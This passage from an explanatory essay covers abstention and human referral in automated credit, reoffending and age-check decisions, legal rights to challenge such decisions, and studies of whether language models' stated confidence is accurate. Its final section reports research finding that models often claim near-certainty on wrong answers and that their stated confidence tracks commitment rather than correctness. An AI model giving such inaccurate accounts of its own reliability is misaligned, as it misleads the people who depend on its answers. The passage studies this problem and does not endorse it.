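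O'Neill and Costello worry instead that people in small groups will be referred too often, because a system has less evidence about them and so tends to be less confident. In a widely used set of American income data, they grouped people with identical recorded traits. They found that 37% of the non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people. The same people could be referred more often than others and also suffer confident mistakes more often when the system does decide their cases.

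When a group is small, O'Neill and Costello's system uses the broader groups that a person belongs to instead of abstaining. This avoids a referral but brings back the reference class problem. The system abstains when there is enough evidence to rule out both a yes and a no for everyone in a group. In the COMPAS data, for example, it abstained on a group of 126 defendants with identical recorded facts, 45% of whom reoffended within two years. Other models predicted that none of them would. The system abstained on about 10% of the people in the COMPAS data and half of those in the income data. On the COMPAS cases that it did decide, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the best of the other models. However, O'Neill and Costello built and tested it on the same records, so it might do less well with new defendants.

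This kind of abstention makes most sense if the two mistakes are about equally bad. The lender, whose threshold is 15%, could easily decide about a 45% risk. A reviewer who sees only the same recorded facts could not pick out which of the 126 will reoffend any better than the system could.

Schreuder and Chzhen instead let the decision-maker choose how often the system abstains for each group. Their method adjusts an existing model so that, among the cases it decides, each group gets favourable decisions at the same rate. A decision-maker could send more people from a disadvantaged group to human review. This helps them only if the reviewers are accurate and fair, which Schreuder and Chzhen assume but warn users not to take for granted.

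Lenders and colleagues have the system abstain when a prediction looks unfair as well as when it is uncertain. The system first checks whether the person belongs to a group that the model seems to treat badly, then compares her with similar people inside and outside a favoured group, such as white men. A confident prediction that fails these checks goes to a reviewer with the reason, which would give the reviewer a specific point to examine. But if a prediction is both uncertain and apparently unfair, the system reverses it. This could get a refused applicant a loan without delay, but it might also deny a loan to someone in a favoured group without anyone reviewing the decision.

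### Hiding a doubtful prediction or showing it with a warning

Unequal referral can also be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines this under UK law, using hypothetical systems for consumer credit and reoffending risk in which a loan officer or judge makes the final decision. The paper compares two options for an uncertain prediction, which are to withhold it so that the officer or judge decides unaided, or to show it with a yellow flag.

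They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a risk p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the risk is 0% or 100%, and peaks at 1 when the risk is 50%. If a decision-maker set the limit at 0.9, the system would flag risks between about 32% and 68%. It would flag the lender's applicants at 40% but not those at 20%. It also wouldn't flag someone at 16%, even though a tiny change in her risk would get her the loan. Entropy therefore identifies borderline cases only if the decision changes at around 50%, as Sargeant and colleagues assume it does.

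The Equality Act 2010 bans direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The law allows almost no justification for it. Sargeant and colleagues think neither method is likely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership, including data quality.

Indirect discrimination is more likely. It occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The argument against withholding predictions has three steps:

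1. The uncertainty limit is a rule that applies to everybody.
2. If the training data contains less information about some groups, their members will more often lose the system's help. In the credit example, they will face longer waits and depend more on which loan officer they get.
3. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but the decision-maker must show that withholding predictions achieves it and that no less discriminatory method would do. It could recalibrate the model, use different limits for different groups, or show the prediction with a warning.

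Setting different limits for different groups might itself cause legal problems, since the system would then treat people differently based on characteristics such as race.

A warning is easier to defend because everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer loses no information, but it could still harm the people it is meant to help. Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned about the case where the system predicts that an applicant will repay but flags the prediction as uncertain, and the loan officer refuses her. The officer may know something the system doesn't, be prejudiced, or take the flag as a reason to say no. They cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which most decisions to overrule an algorithm either were no better than random or favoured already advantaged groups. A small number of decision-makers did better than the algorithm, but nobody has found a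 reliable way to identify them in advance.

The law is stricter for public bodies, as in the reoffending example. Public authorities in Britain have a duty to consider how their actions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its face recognition software was biased. Nobody had to prove that the software was biased. A private lender has no such duty, so a rejected applicant would have to show that the rule put her group at a disadvantage, and she is unlikely to have the figures to do that.

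Sargeant and colleagues conclude that the warning is legally preferable but that nobody knows whether it leads to better decisions. They doubt that Wisconsin's required written warnings about COMPAS scores help much, since judges have limited means of evaluating such a tool and a score they have seen can still sway them. They want studies of whether people overrule flagged predictions more often for some groups than for others.

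### What happens after a referral

Referring cases to a reviewer reduces mistakes only if the reviewer is right about them more often than the system is. In the earlier example, the system was right about 60% of its 160 least certain cases. A reviewer who gets 70% of them right would reduce the mistakes from 64 to 48. One who gets 55% right would increase them to 72, and the people concerned would also wait longer for their decisions.

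Much of the research on human review concerns reviewers who have seen the system's answer. Sargeant and colleagues cite a number of studies in which reviewers often followed wrong recommendations, and some in which explanations made them more likely to agree whether or not the system was right. These findings are a problem for warnings, but they are less informative about reviewers who see no prediction. Those reviewers might be less biased, though they lack whatever information the prediction contained. In decisions about loans and reoffending, they also cannot look up the right answer.

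A reviewer's involvement can also weaken the person's legal position. UK law now gives people certain safeguards, such as a right to contest a decision, when there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Even if the reviewer approves nearly everything, a company might be able to argue that those safeguards don't apply.

A referral can also harm the person while she waits. A patient can usually start treatment before the scan if the doctor is worried enough, but an applicant who waits three weeks for a loan officer may lose the flat she wanted to buy, so for her a long referral is hardly different from a refusal. Chow's rule assigns every referral the same penalty, but the actual harm depends on how long the review takes and which outcome applies until it ends.

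### Age checks

Age checks show how abstention can work when a better test exists. Facial age estimation judges how old a person is from a picture of their face. In its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, tells online services that use it to set a "challenge age" above the legal limit, as British shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are over 18. Anyone whose estimated age is below the challenge age has to pass a second check, such as a comparison of their face with a photo ID.

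Suppose an estimator is right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 years. The share of people who would pass on the estimate alone is:

| True age | Threshold of 18 | Threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 39% | 1% |
| 20 | 72% | 8% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 92% |

Raising the threshold to 25 stops nearly all the 17-year-olds, but it puts most of the burden on young adults, since 92% of 20-year-olds then need a second check, compared with 28% before.

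The usual accuracy figures leave out this burden on young adults. NIST, the US standards institute, counts a false positive when the software estimates that someone younger than the challenge age has reached it, and a false negative when it puts someone older than the challenge age below it. With a challenge age of 25, a 20-year-old who is estimated to be 22 and has to find her passport counts as neither. In NIST's first round of tests in 2024, false positive rates at that challenge age ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. The lowest rate in a later round was 1.7%, according to the same outlet's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Better software should allow a smaller margin, which would spare more young adults the second check.

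The arrangement is fair to adults in one important respect, because the estimate alone can let somebody in but can't finally keep anybody out, provided that the second check is available and works. It isn't clear how often that is so. For its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom collected data from 32 pornography, dating and social media services, which carried out over 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025. From July to November, an average of about 58% of the people who completed a check were judged to be over 18 or above the challenge age. Ofcom could not tell how many of the remaining 42% went on to pass a second check, so that group is an unknown mixture of children and adults. Many services offered no way to appeal, and only six supplied figures on how many appeals succeeded.

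A second check is also of little use to someone who can't or won't take it. Ofcom surveyed British adults and older teenagers about pornography sites, and eight in ten were uncomfortable with proving their age by credit card. The British government plans to introduce an age limit of 16 for some social media in 2027. Ofcom told the government in the *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott* (2026) that fewer methods are available at that age than at 18. Credit cards, for example, are only for adults, so a 16-year-old whose face looks younger may need a passport or another document she doesn't have.

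OpenAI handles doubt differently in ChatGPT. Its system predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the topics the user discusses, the times of day they are active and the age of the account. The company wrote in *Building towards age prediction* that even advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age, and that it would use the under-18 version whenever it was not confident. An adult the system can't place therefore gets the teenagers' version, which reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. The default when the system abstains is thus adverse, but fairly mild because the account keeps working.

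When the system was introduced, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) promised that misplaced adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, a verification company. By November 2026, however, OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, said that only adults whose accounts had moved from the adult version to the teenagers' version could verify their age at any time; for others, the option varied by account, and a fault in the mobile app was showing it to people who couldn't use it. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a government ID as well as a selfie. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that many of the adults affected minded the extra step less than being misjudged and having to hand over more personal details to correct the mistake.

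Still, an adult who passes the age check has solved the problem permanently, because OpenAI then stops predicting her age. She doesn't need to know how confident the system was or why it classified her as a teenager.

### When a referral gives the person something to do

Age checks work well because age is a settled fact and many people have a document that proves it. Similarly, an ultrasound scan shows whether the patient with a suspected blood clot has one. In both cases, the next step adds information that the system didn't have.

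A student whose essay gets a doubtful score has no document that proves who wrote it, but a referral could let her show her drafts or discuss the essay with someone who knows the subject.

A loan applicant can learn something about her risk from being referred to a loan officer. If a referral costs the lender €400, its best policy is to lend automatically below a risk of about 12%, refuse automatically above 33% and refer everybody in between. An applicant who knows this policy and learns that she has been referred can conclude that her risk is in that range. A permanent job contract that halves her odds of default would bring her below the 15% threshold if her risk was 26% or less, so it is probably worth sending. But this can help her only if the lender tells her about the referral before the officer decides, and if the officer is allowed to take the contract into account.

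## The view that the person needs grounds for a challenge

According to the fourth view, institutions should give people the means to find and use evidence for a challenge, and a confidence figure is a poor substitute. A permanent job contract may help a refused loan applicant more than any statement of how sure the lender's system was, because a loan officer can check the contract and take it into account. She can't do much with a risk figure of 20% alone, but she can dispute the facts behind it, for example by proving that a debt in her file belongs to somebody else.

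### Contestation and recourse

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it would have approved her if her credit card debt had been €2,000 lower. If the debt is hers, she can pay off that amount and apply again. This is called recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision later. If the credit bureau has put a stranger's debt in her file, she should challenge the refusal as wrong given the facts at the time, which is called contestation.

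Recourse is based on the assumption that the lender was right. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that successful recourse changes the facts as well as the decision, so the applicant gets the loan and can also repay it. Someone who contests a decision, by contrast, claims that it was wrong on the facts from the start.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse is cooperative, while contestation is adversarial. A lender that advises people to pay off their credit cards gains better customers, but if it helps them find its mistakes, it may lose their trust or face legal claims. Recourse and contestation also need different information. Advice for next time is useful only if it concerns something a person can change, such as her work experience, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns something she can't change, such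 as her race or age. An employer could give every rejected candidate sound career advice without revealing that it would have interviewed some of them if they had been white.

Huang and Grote also distinguish between evidence that is enough to trigger a review and evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. They use the first, lower standard and consider only fully automated decisions. When a human makes the final decision, as in Robert Dillon's arrest, the person affected also has to find out how that human interpreted the score.

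### What an explanation of the model can prove

Many researchers have hoped that explanations of a model's output would help people challenge it. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common kinds:

- A counterfactual explanation describes a very similar case that would have received the opposite decision.
- LIME runs the model on many slight variations of a case and fits a simple formula to the results, which gives each fact a weight for or against the person.
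- An anchor is a set of facts that nearly always produces the same decision in similar cases, whatever the other facts are.

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change would have led to a different decision. To detect a mistake with one, the person has to compare it with a rule of thumb, such as "similar people should get similar decisions". Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit records and found a rejected applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. The model would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make approval more likely, so the applicant seems to have a strong case for challenging the decision.

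However, the approval could be the mistake. Suppose a lender requires at least a 50% chance of repayment, and its faulty model gives everyone double their true chance. The lender refuses a man whose true chance is 20% because the model rates him at 40%, and it approves a similar woman whose true chance is 26% because the model rates her at 52%. The lender has treated two similar people differently, but its refusal was right, and the consistent remedy would be to refuse them both.

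LIME provides even weaker evidence. In the German example, it gave the size of the loan a positive weight, which suggests that the model's estimate is wrong for someone like this applicant. But a model can still make the right decision when its probability estimate is wrong. For example, it might approve someone because it estimates an 80% chance of repayment when the true chance is 60%. Anchors can reveal a wrong decision in a similar case, but the decision about the person might still be correct.

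The rules of thumb can also be wrong. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income can be a bad sign if it comes from unstable self-employment. The German example also makes the method look better than it should, because Freiesleben and colleagues let the model become far too complex for its data. The model was right in about 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. A better model would probably produce fewer oddities for applicants to point out.

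Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful, because they ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review. "You would have been offered an interview if you had been white" clearly meets that standard. They also discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whose rejections for service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit. It would help him to learn that a better personality test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his disorder explained the result and didn't affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point.

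An employer that chooses which explanation to give a rejected applicant can choose a harmless one. It might tell him that he would have got an interview with more work experience, which could be just as true as an explanation that reveals discrimination. Checking for every form of discrimination is laborious, since a model could favour white men without favouring white people or men in general. With two traits there are three combinations to test, counting each trait alone, and with ten there are 1,023.

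Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Without a limit, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. The case worker is needed because people may not realise which facts matter. This would be expensive, and people who are already well off might learn to game the model fastest.

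### When 35 of 100 equally good models would say yes

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three grounds that can justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models, the predictive multiplicity described earlier. They count two models as equally good if the same development process could have produced either, for example from different random starting points.

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant, and 35 of 100 equally good models would approve her. Her true risk, given the recorded facts about her, is either below the lender's 15% threshold or not, so the lender's rule has one correct answer, though nobody knows what it is.

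| Correct answer under the lender's rule | Models that get it right | Models that get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve her | 35 | 65 |
| Refuse her | 65 | 35 |

At least 35 of the models are wrong about her in either case. If the lender's model is in effect a random pick from the 100, the chance that it misapplies the rule to her is at least 35%. In general, if a share a of the models would approve someone, the chance of an error is at least the smaller of a and 1 − a.

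The 35% minimum chance of error applies only before the lender picks a model. She knows that it picked one of the 65 that refuse her. If the correct answer is to refuse her, all 65 are right, and the 35 mistaken models are ones the lender didn't use. The chance that her refusal is wrong is therefore the chance that the correct answer is to approve her. The theorem doesn't determine that chance, which could be below 35%.

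We can get the missing figure if we also assume that the correct answer is like the output of one more model drawn at random from the same process. There is then a 35% chance that the correct answer is to approve her, so the refusal has exactly a 35% chance of being wrong, not at least 35%. The bound also does not depend on which side has the majority. If 65 of the models would approve her and the lender's model still refused her, the bound would again be 35%, but under this extra assumption the refusal would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

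The theorem's own assumptions can fail too:

- It assumes that the recorded facts about the applicant are correct. If they aren't, all 100 models may be answering a question about somebody else.
- It assumes that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. A lender that kept the model with the fewest mistakes on new cases has some reason, though a weak one if the differences were small enough to be luck.
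- It assumes a random sample of models. Even then, 35 out of 100 is an estimate, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 26% to 44%. A lender that chose the models itself could also choose ones that agree.

The bound is also zero when all the models agree, even though, as in Catalonia, they may all be wrong.

Disagreement among models also may not be a reason to reverse a decision. A lender that trusts all 100 models equally should average their estimates instead of counting votes. If 65 models put the applicant's risk at 20% and 35 put it at 10%, the average is 16.5%, and the lender should still refuse her. If the 35 put it at 4%, the average is 14.4%, and the lender should approve her.

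Models can disagree about a person because their estimates are all close to the threshold or because they are far apart. In the first case, the lender could afford to be generous. With the profits and losses assumed earlier, a loan at a risk of 14.5% earns €20 on average and one at 15.5% loses €20. In the second case, the lender should find out more about the applicant. In both cases, disagreement is a good reason for a review, but the applicant would usually need something else to win it.

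### Wrong data and missing evidence

Incorrect data is often a better ground for a challenge. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because, according to its records, her debt is too high for her income. The records might be out of date, or a clerk might have made a mistake. An explanation would reveal such an error only if it happened to mention the ratio of debt to income, but the bank could show her the record instead.

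Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people run the model on corrected data. If Aisha can prove that the corrected figures are true and they produce an approval, the bank can hardly defend its refusal without questioning the model it relies on. A correction won't always be enough, and a person can't dispute an entry she hasn't seen.

The other ground is "overruling evidence", meaning facts the model didn't use that would change the decision. One example is an accused student's drafts, which her professor can consider even if the detector can't use them. Freiesleben and colleagues base this ground on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence.

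They also offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is true if the threshold is 50%, but it can fail at the lender's threshold of 15%. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 10% risk of default, so the lender approves them all and 10 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have a 20% risk. The lender refuses the second 50, of whom 40 would have repaid. Its wrong decisions rise from 10 to 40, although its profit rises from €20,000 to €30,000.

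More evidence thus helps lenders by their own measure, but it doesn't help every applicant. Applicants with a favorable document gain by submitting it, but if lenders come to expect the document, those without one may be worse off, even if most of them would repay.

The applicant also has to say how much her evidence matters, because the lender has no model that includes it. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate, and think lenders should be especially willing to listen when the model performs poorly or is uncertain about the person. No evidence could prevent some mistakes, such as refusing a loan to a poor applicant who later wins the lottery and could have repaid it.

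A good objection to the model's reasoning may not overturn its conclusion. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that can cause the body to store too much iron, so the model's reasoning doesn't apply to him. But thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness. He could show that the model's reasoning was wrong, which would justify a review, but its rating would still be right.

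### The right to be an exception

A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail until his trial can't prove that this was a mistake, because he never had the chance to show that he would turn up in court. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that he could still have a valid complaint about how the judge used a risk score.

They argue that every rule learned from data misjudges some people, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The data may include too few people like them, or the rule may be too simple or leave out an important fact. A good average record therefore doesn't entitle a decision-maker to assume that the rule suits a particular person. Before seriously harming someone, the decision-maker should be confident enough that she is not an exception, and the greater the harm, the more confident it needs to be. Software makes this more pressing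 because a candidate whom a popular hiring tool underrates may be rejected for job after job, whereas human recruiters tend to make different mistakes.

Cen and Raghavan would consider how much harm the decision could do, how fully the rule accounts for the person's circumstances, and how much uncertainty remains. More information cannot remove all the uncertainty. Their extreme example is a system that predicts at birth whether a child will commit murder. However much data it had on the newborn, too much would depend on later events to justify locking the child up for life. A decision can also violate the right even if it is correct. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, even those who happened to get the correct sentence would have a complaint.

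The difficulty is how confident a decision-maker has to be. If the lender had to be at least 50% sure that someone would default before refusing her, it would have to lend to all 1,000 of its applicants, and a profit of €220,000 would become a loss of €40,000. Cen and Raghavan do not set a figure, but they suggest a procedure, modelled on American employment discrimination law, that would let the lender defend itself:

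1. The person shows that the decision-maker did not properly consider the harm, her circumstances or the uncertainty.
2. The decision-maker can reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others.
3. The person can still win by proposing an alternative that does better without those costs.

At the second stage, the lender could probably defeat a demand to lend to everyone, but it would find it harder to explain why a loan officer couldn't spend ten minutes reviewing a job contract.

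The right would also move some of the burden of proof. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because his COMPAS score rested on public data and information about him, so he could have denied or explained anything that was wrong. Cen and Raghavan reply that this put an enormous burden on him, because he would have had to verify both his own data and the data behind the tool, while the tool's method was a trade secret. Under their proposal, the state would have to show that the score was suitable for use on him.

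### What the law provides now

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people some of what they need to challenge a decision. Article 15 gives them access to their data and, if a decision was automated, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 bans decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

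In the case behind *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice's ruling on credit scoring, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because companies that receive such scores generally don't know how the bureau calculates them.

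The CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score itself can be the decision. The bureau must then meet Article 22's requirements, and any national law that authorises such scoring must include a right to challenge it. The woman had complained to the regulator in 2018, five years before the ruling, and the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

The CJEU considered Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the assessment company sent her information, including a score, that suggested she had very good credit.

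The CJEU held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had actually used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such counterfactual explanations rarely prove that a decision was wrong. But the court also confirmed a separate right under Article 15 to check that the data are correct, which supports one of their stronger grounds for a challenge. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

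Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably covers the other two grounds as well. The right to give one's point of view does fit the ground of new evidence, though it doesn't oblige the lender to accept that evidence. Neither ruling requires a company to reveal how often equally good models disagree.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision. It covers many uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring, and applies even if a human made the final decision. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed in 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 86 may be of little use to people before then.

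American credit law is more specific about reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the main reasons or tell her she can ask for them, and "you did not reach the required score" does not count as a reason. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her get a free copy and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose her score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered hers.

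| Law | Probability | Error rate | Reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Her score, which may or may not be one | No | Yes, if the decision was automated | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | Through Article 15 | Yes, by a human being |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A score, usually not a probability | No | Key factors | Of the data, not the decision |

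None of these laws requires the institution to tell a person how often decisions like hers are wrong. Under the GDPR's preamble, companies should minimise errors, but they don't have to tell applicants how common errors are. The reasons given for a refusal don't reveal the threshold for approval either. An American applicant may learn that her card balances are too high without learning how far she was from approval.

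### How often people appeal and win

Few institutions publish figures on challenges to automated decisions, as Ofcom found with age checks.

American health insurance has better records, though they mix decisions by staff with decisions that software helped to make. Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of the public programme for older and disabled people. According to the health research organisation KFF, its insurers refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of those appealed.

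Of every 100 refusals, about 10 were reversed on appeal and 88 were never appealed. Nobody knows how many of those 88 were also wrong. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the success rate would be lower among the rest. But if even a quarter of the 88 would have been reversed on appeal, the patients who lost out by not appealing would outnumber those who won by more than two to one.

An insurer may reverse a reasonable decision because a doctor has since sent a document that was missing from the original request. It still helps the patient to know that appeals with new documents often succeed, and she couldn't learn that from a figure for how confident the insurer had been.

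### Choosing which decisions to fight

Still, people can't fight every decision, and a confidence figure can help them choose which to challenge. Huang and Grote accept that information about a model's uncertainty can support a challenge, and Cen and Raghavan make uncertainty part of their test. Weak evidence can be enough to justify an appeal by someone close to the threshold, as the earlier calculation showed. A score can also help people choose an argument, since equally good models are more likely to disagree about someone at 16% than about someone at 40%.

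But the figure could also discourage the people with the best cases. Suppose a credit bureau has put a stranger's unpaid debts in the files of 20 of the lender's 1,000 applicants, and all 20 are among the 200 with a score of 40% as a result. One in ten people in that group then has a wrong file, and nobody with a lower score does. Equally good models would probably agree about these 20, since they would all use the same false data. Someone whose score is much worse than she expected therefore has more reason to check her file, although a review of the same data would be less likely to help her.

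A system's stated confidence matters least to someone with conclusive evidence that the system is wrong. Jalil Richardson's work timecards would have been just as strong evidence against a 99% match as they were against an 85% match.

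## Whether a language model's stated confidence tracks being right

Most people can't prove a system wrong as conclusively as Richardson could, so it matters to them how often a confident system is right. This is hard to find out when the system is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. An employer can give such a model a CV, ask whether the applicant is suitable, and get the answer "no, 90% confident". The 90% is verbalized confidence, which the model writes as part of its answer. A lender can check its scores against its records of who defaulted, but an employer may start using a language model without checking the model's stated confidence against anything.

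A language model's stated confidence needs to be calibrated, so that nine in ten answers given at 90% confidence are right, and it also needs to be generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Four ways to get a confidence figure

There are four main ways to find out how confident a language model is:

- Read its token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If "A" has a probability of 0.72 and "B" has 0.08 in a question with two options, the confidence in A is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 90%.
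- Ask the same question several times and count how often the answer is the same.
- Train a probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside the model to predict whether its answer is right.
- Ask the model how confident it is.

Many companies keep their models' token probabilities and internal numbers secret, so outsiders can only question the model, once or repeatedly. Asking repeatedly costs more and can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The model got 48% of them right every time and more than a third wrong every time. When it gave the same wrong answer all ten times, the agreement would have wrongly suggested that the answer was reliable.

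Cacioli compared the other three methods on 1,000 further questions. Asking the model for its confidence gave an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance (0.5). A measure based on token probabilities reached 0.70, and the best probe reached 0.84. The model stated close to maximum confidence in 98% of its answers, of which only 57% were right.

Early results were more encouraging. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and Lin and colleagues taught a model to express its uncertainty in words. But developers turn raw models into chatbots partly by training them on human ratings of their answers, and this can distort the token probabilities. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that asking such a model to state its confidence could give better calibrated figures than its token probabilities, particularly if the prompt had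 it consider several possible answers. The same year, Xiong and colleagues tried various ways of asking and found that models were often overconfident, but that more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

### ConfidenceBench and the Brier score

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the verbalized confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 new multiple-choice questions with four options each and ran every model through them three times. A quarter of the questions required imagining a physical scene, a quarter were precise calculations, and a quarter asked for exact words from well-known books. The rest were about facts that the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models had to give the probability that each answer was right, from 0 to 100.

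The test uses the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is the stated probability for answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A model with a 70% chance of being right will score 0.21 on average if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 90% and 0.30 if it states 100%. A measure whose expected score is best when the model states the true probability is called a proper scoring rule.

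Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% every time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. It is more telling to compare each model's score with the one it would have got if its stated confidence had always equaled its overall accuracy. For a model with accuracy a, that score is a(1 − a).

| | Right answers | Brier score | Score for always stating its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
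| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score, but Opus gave more wrong answers and its confidence better distinguished them from the right ones. Opus's confidence removed over 40% of the error, compared with 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and half for the volunteer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no more informative than knowing that the model is right about 69% of the time, and Flash-Lite's was worse than having none. So "90% confident" can be good evidence from one model and nearly worthless from another, and a rejected applicant rarely knows which model the employer used.

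More computation improved GPT-5's score from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but the score was slightly worse, at 0.121, on the high setting. Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite was among the most recent Google models tested. The leading companies have released stronger models since then. One person wrote all the questions, and the human comparison used one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

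People often see only the wording of an answer, with no percentage. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined the hedges that models add without being asked. Three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

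### What stated confidence measures inside the model

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that a model's stated confidence reflects more than how probable the words of its answer were. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. The model formed a measure of confidence at the line break right after its answer, before it reached the request for a rating, and retrieved that measure when it wrote the rating.

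The researchers copied the model's internal numbers at the line break from a question it had answered with low confidence into one it had answered with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The token probabilities of the answer explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the numbers at the line break explained 38%.

That extra content may have little to do with being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to either give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUC.

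This gap alone proves little. If a model withheld every answer with a confidence below 60%, its confidence would perfectly predict whether it answered, even if it was also an honest estimate of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered, with a median AUC of 0.64, but predicted whether it was right no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. The four reasoning models showed a similar gap, but the evidence from them is weaker because token probabilities are a poorer measure for those models.

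A recruiter who asks the model "are you sure?" may therefore learn only that it will keep its answer, which the recruiter could already have expected from the 90%.

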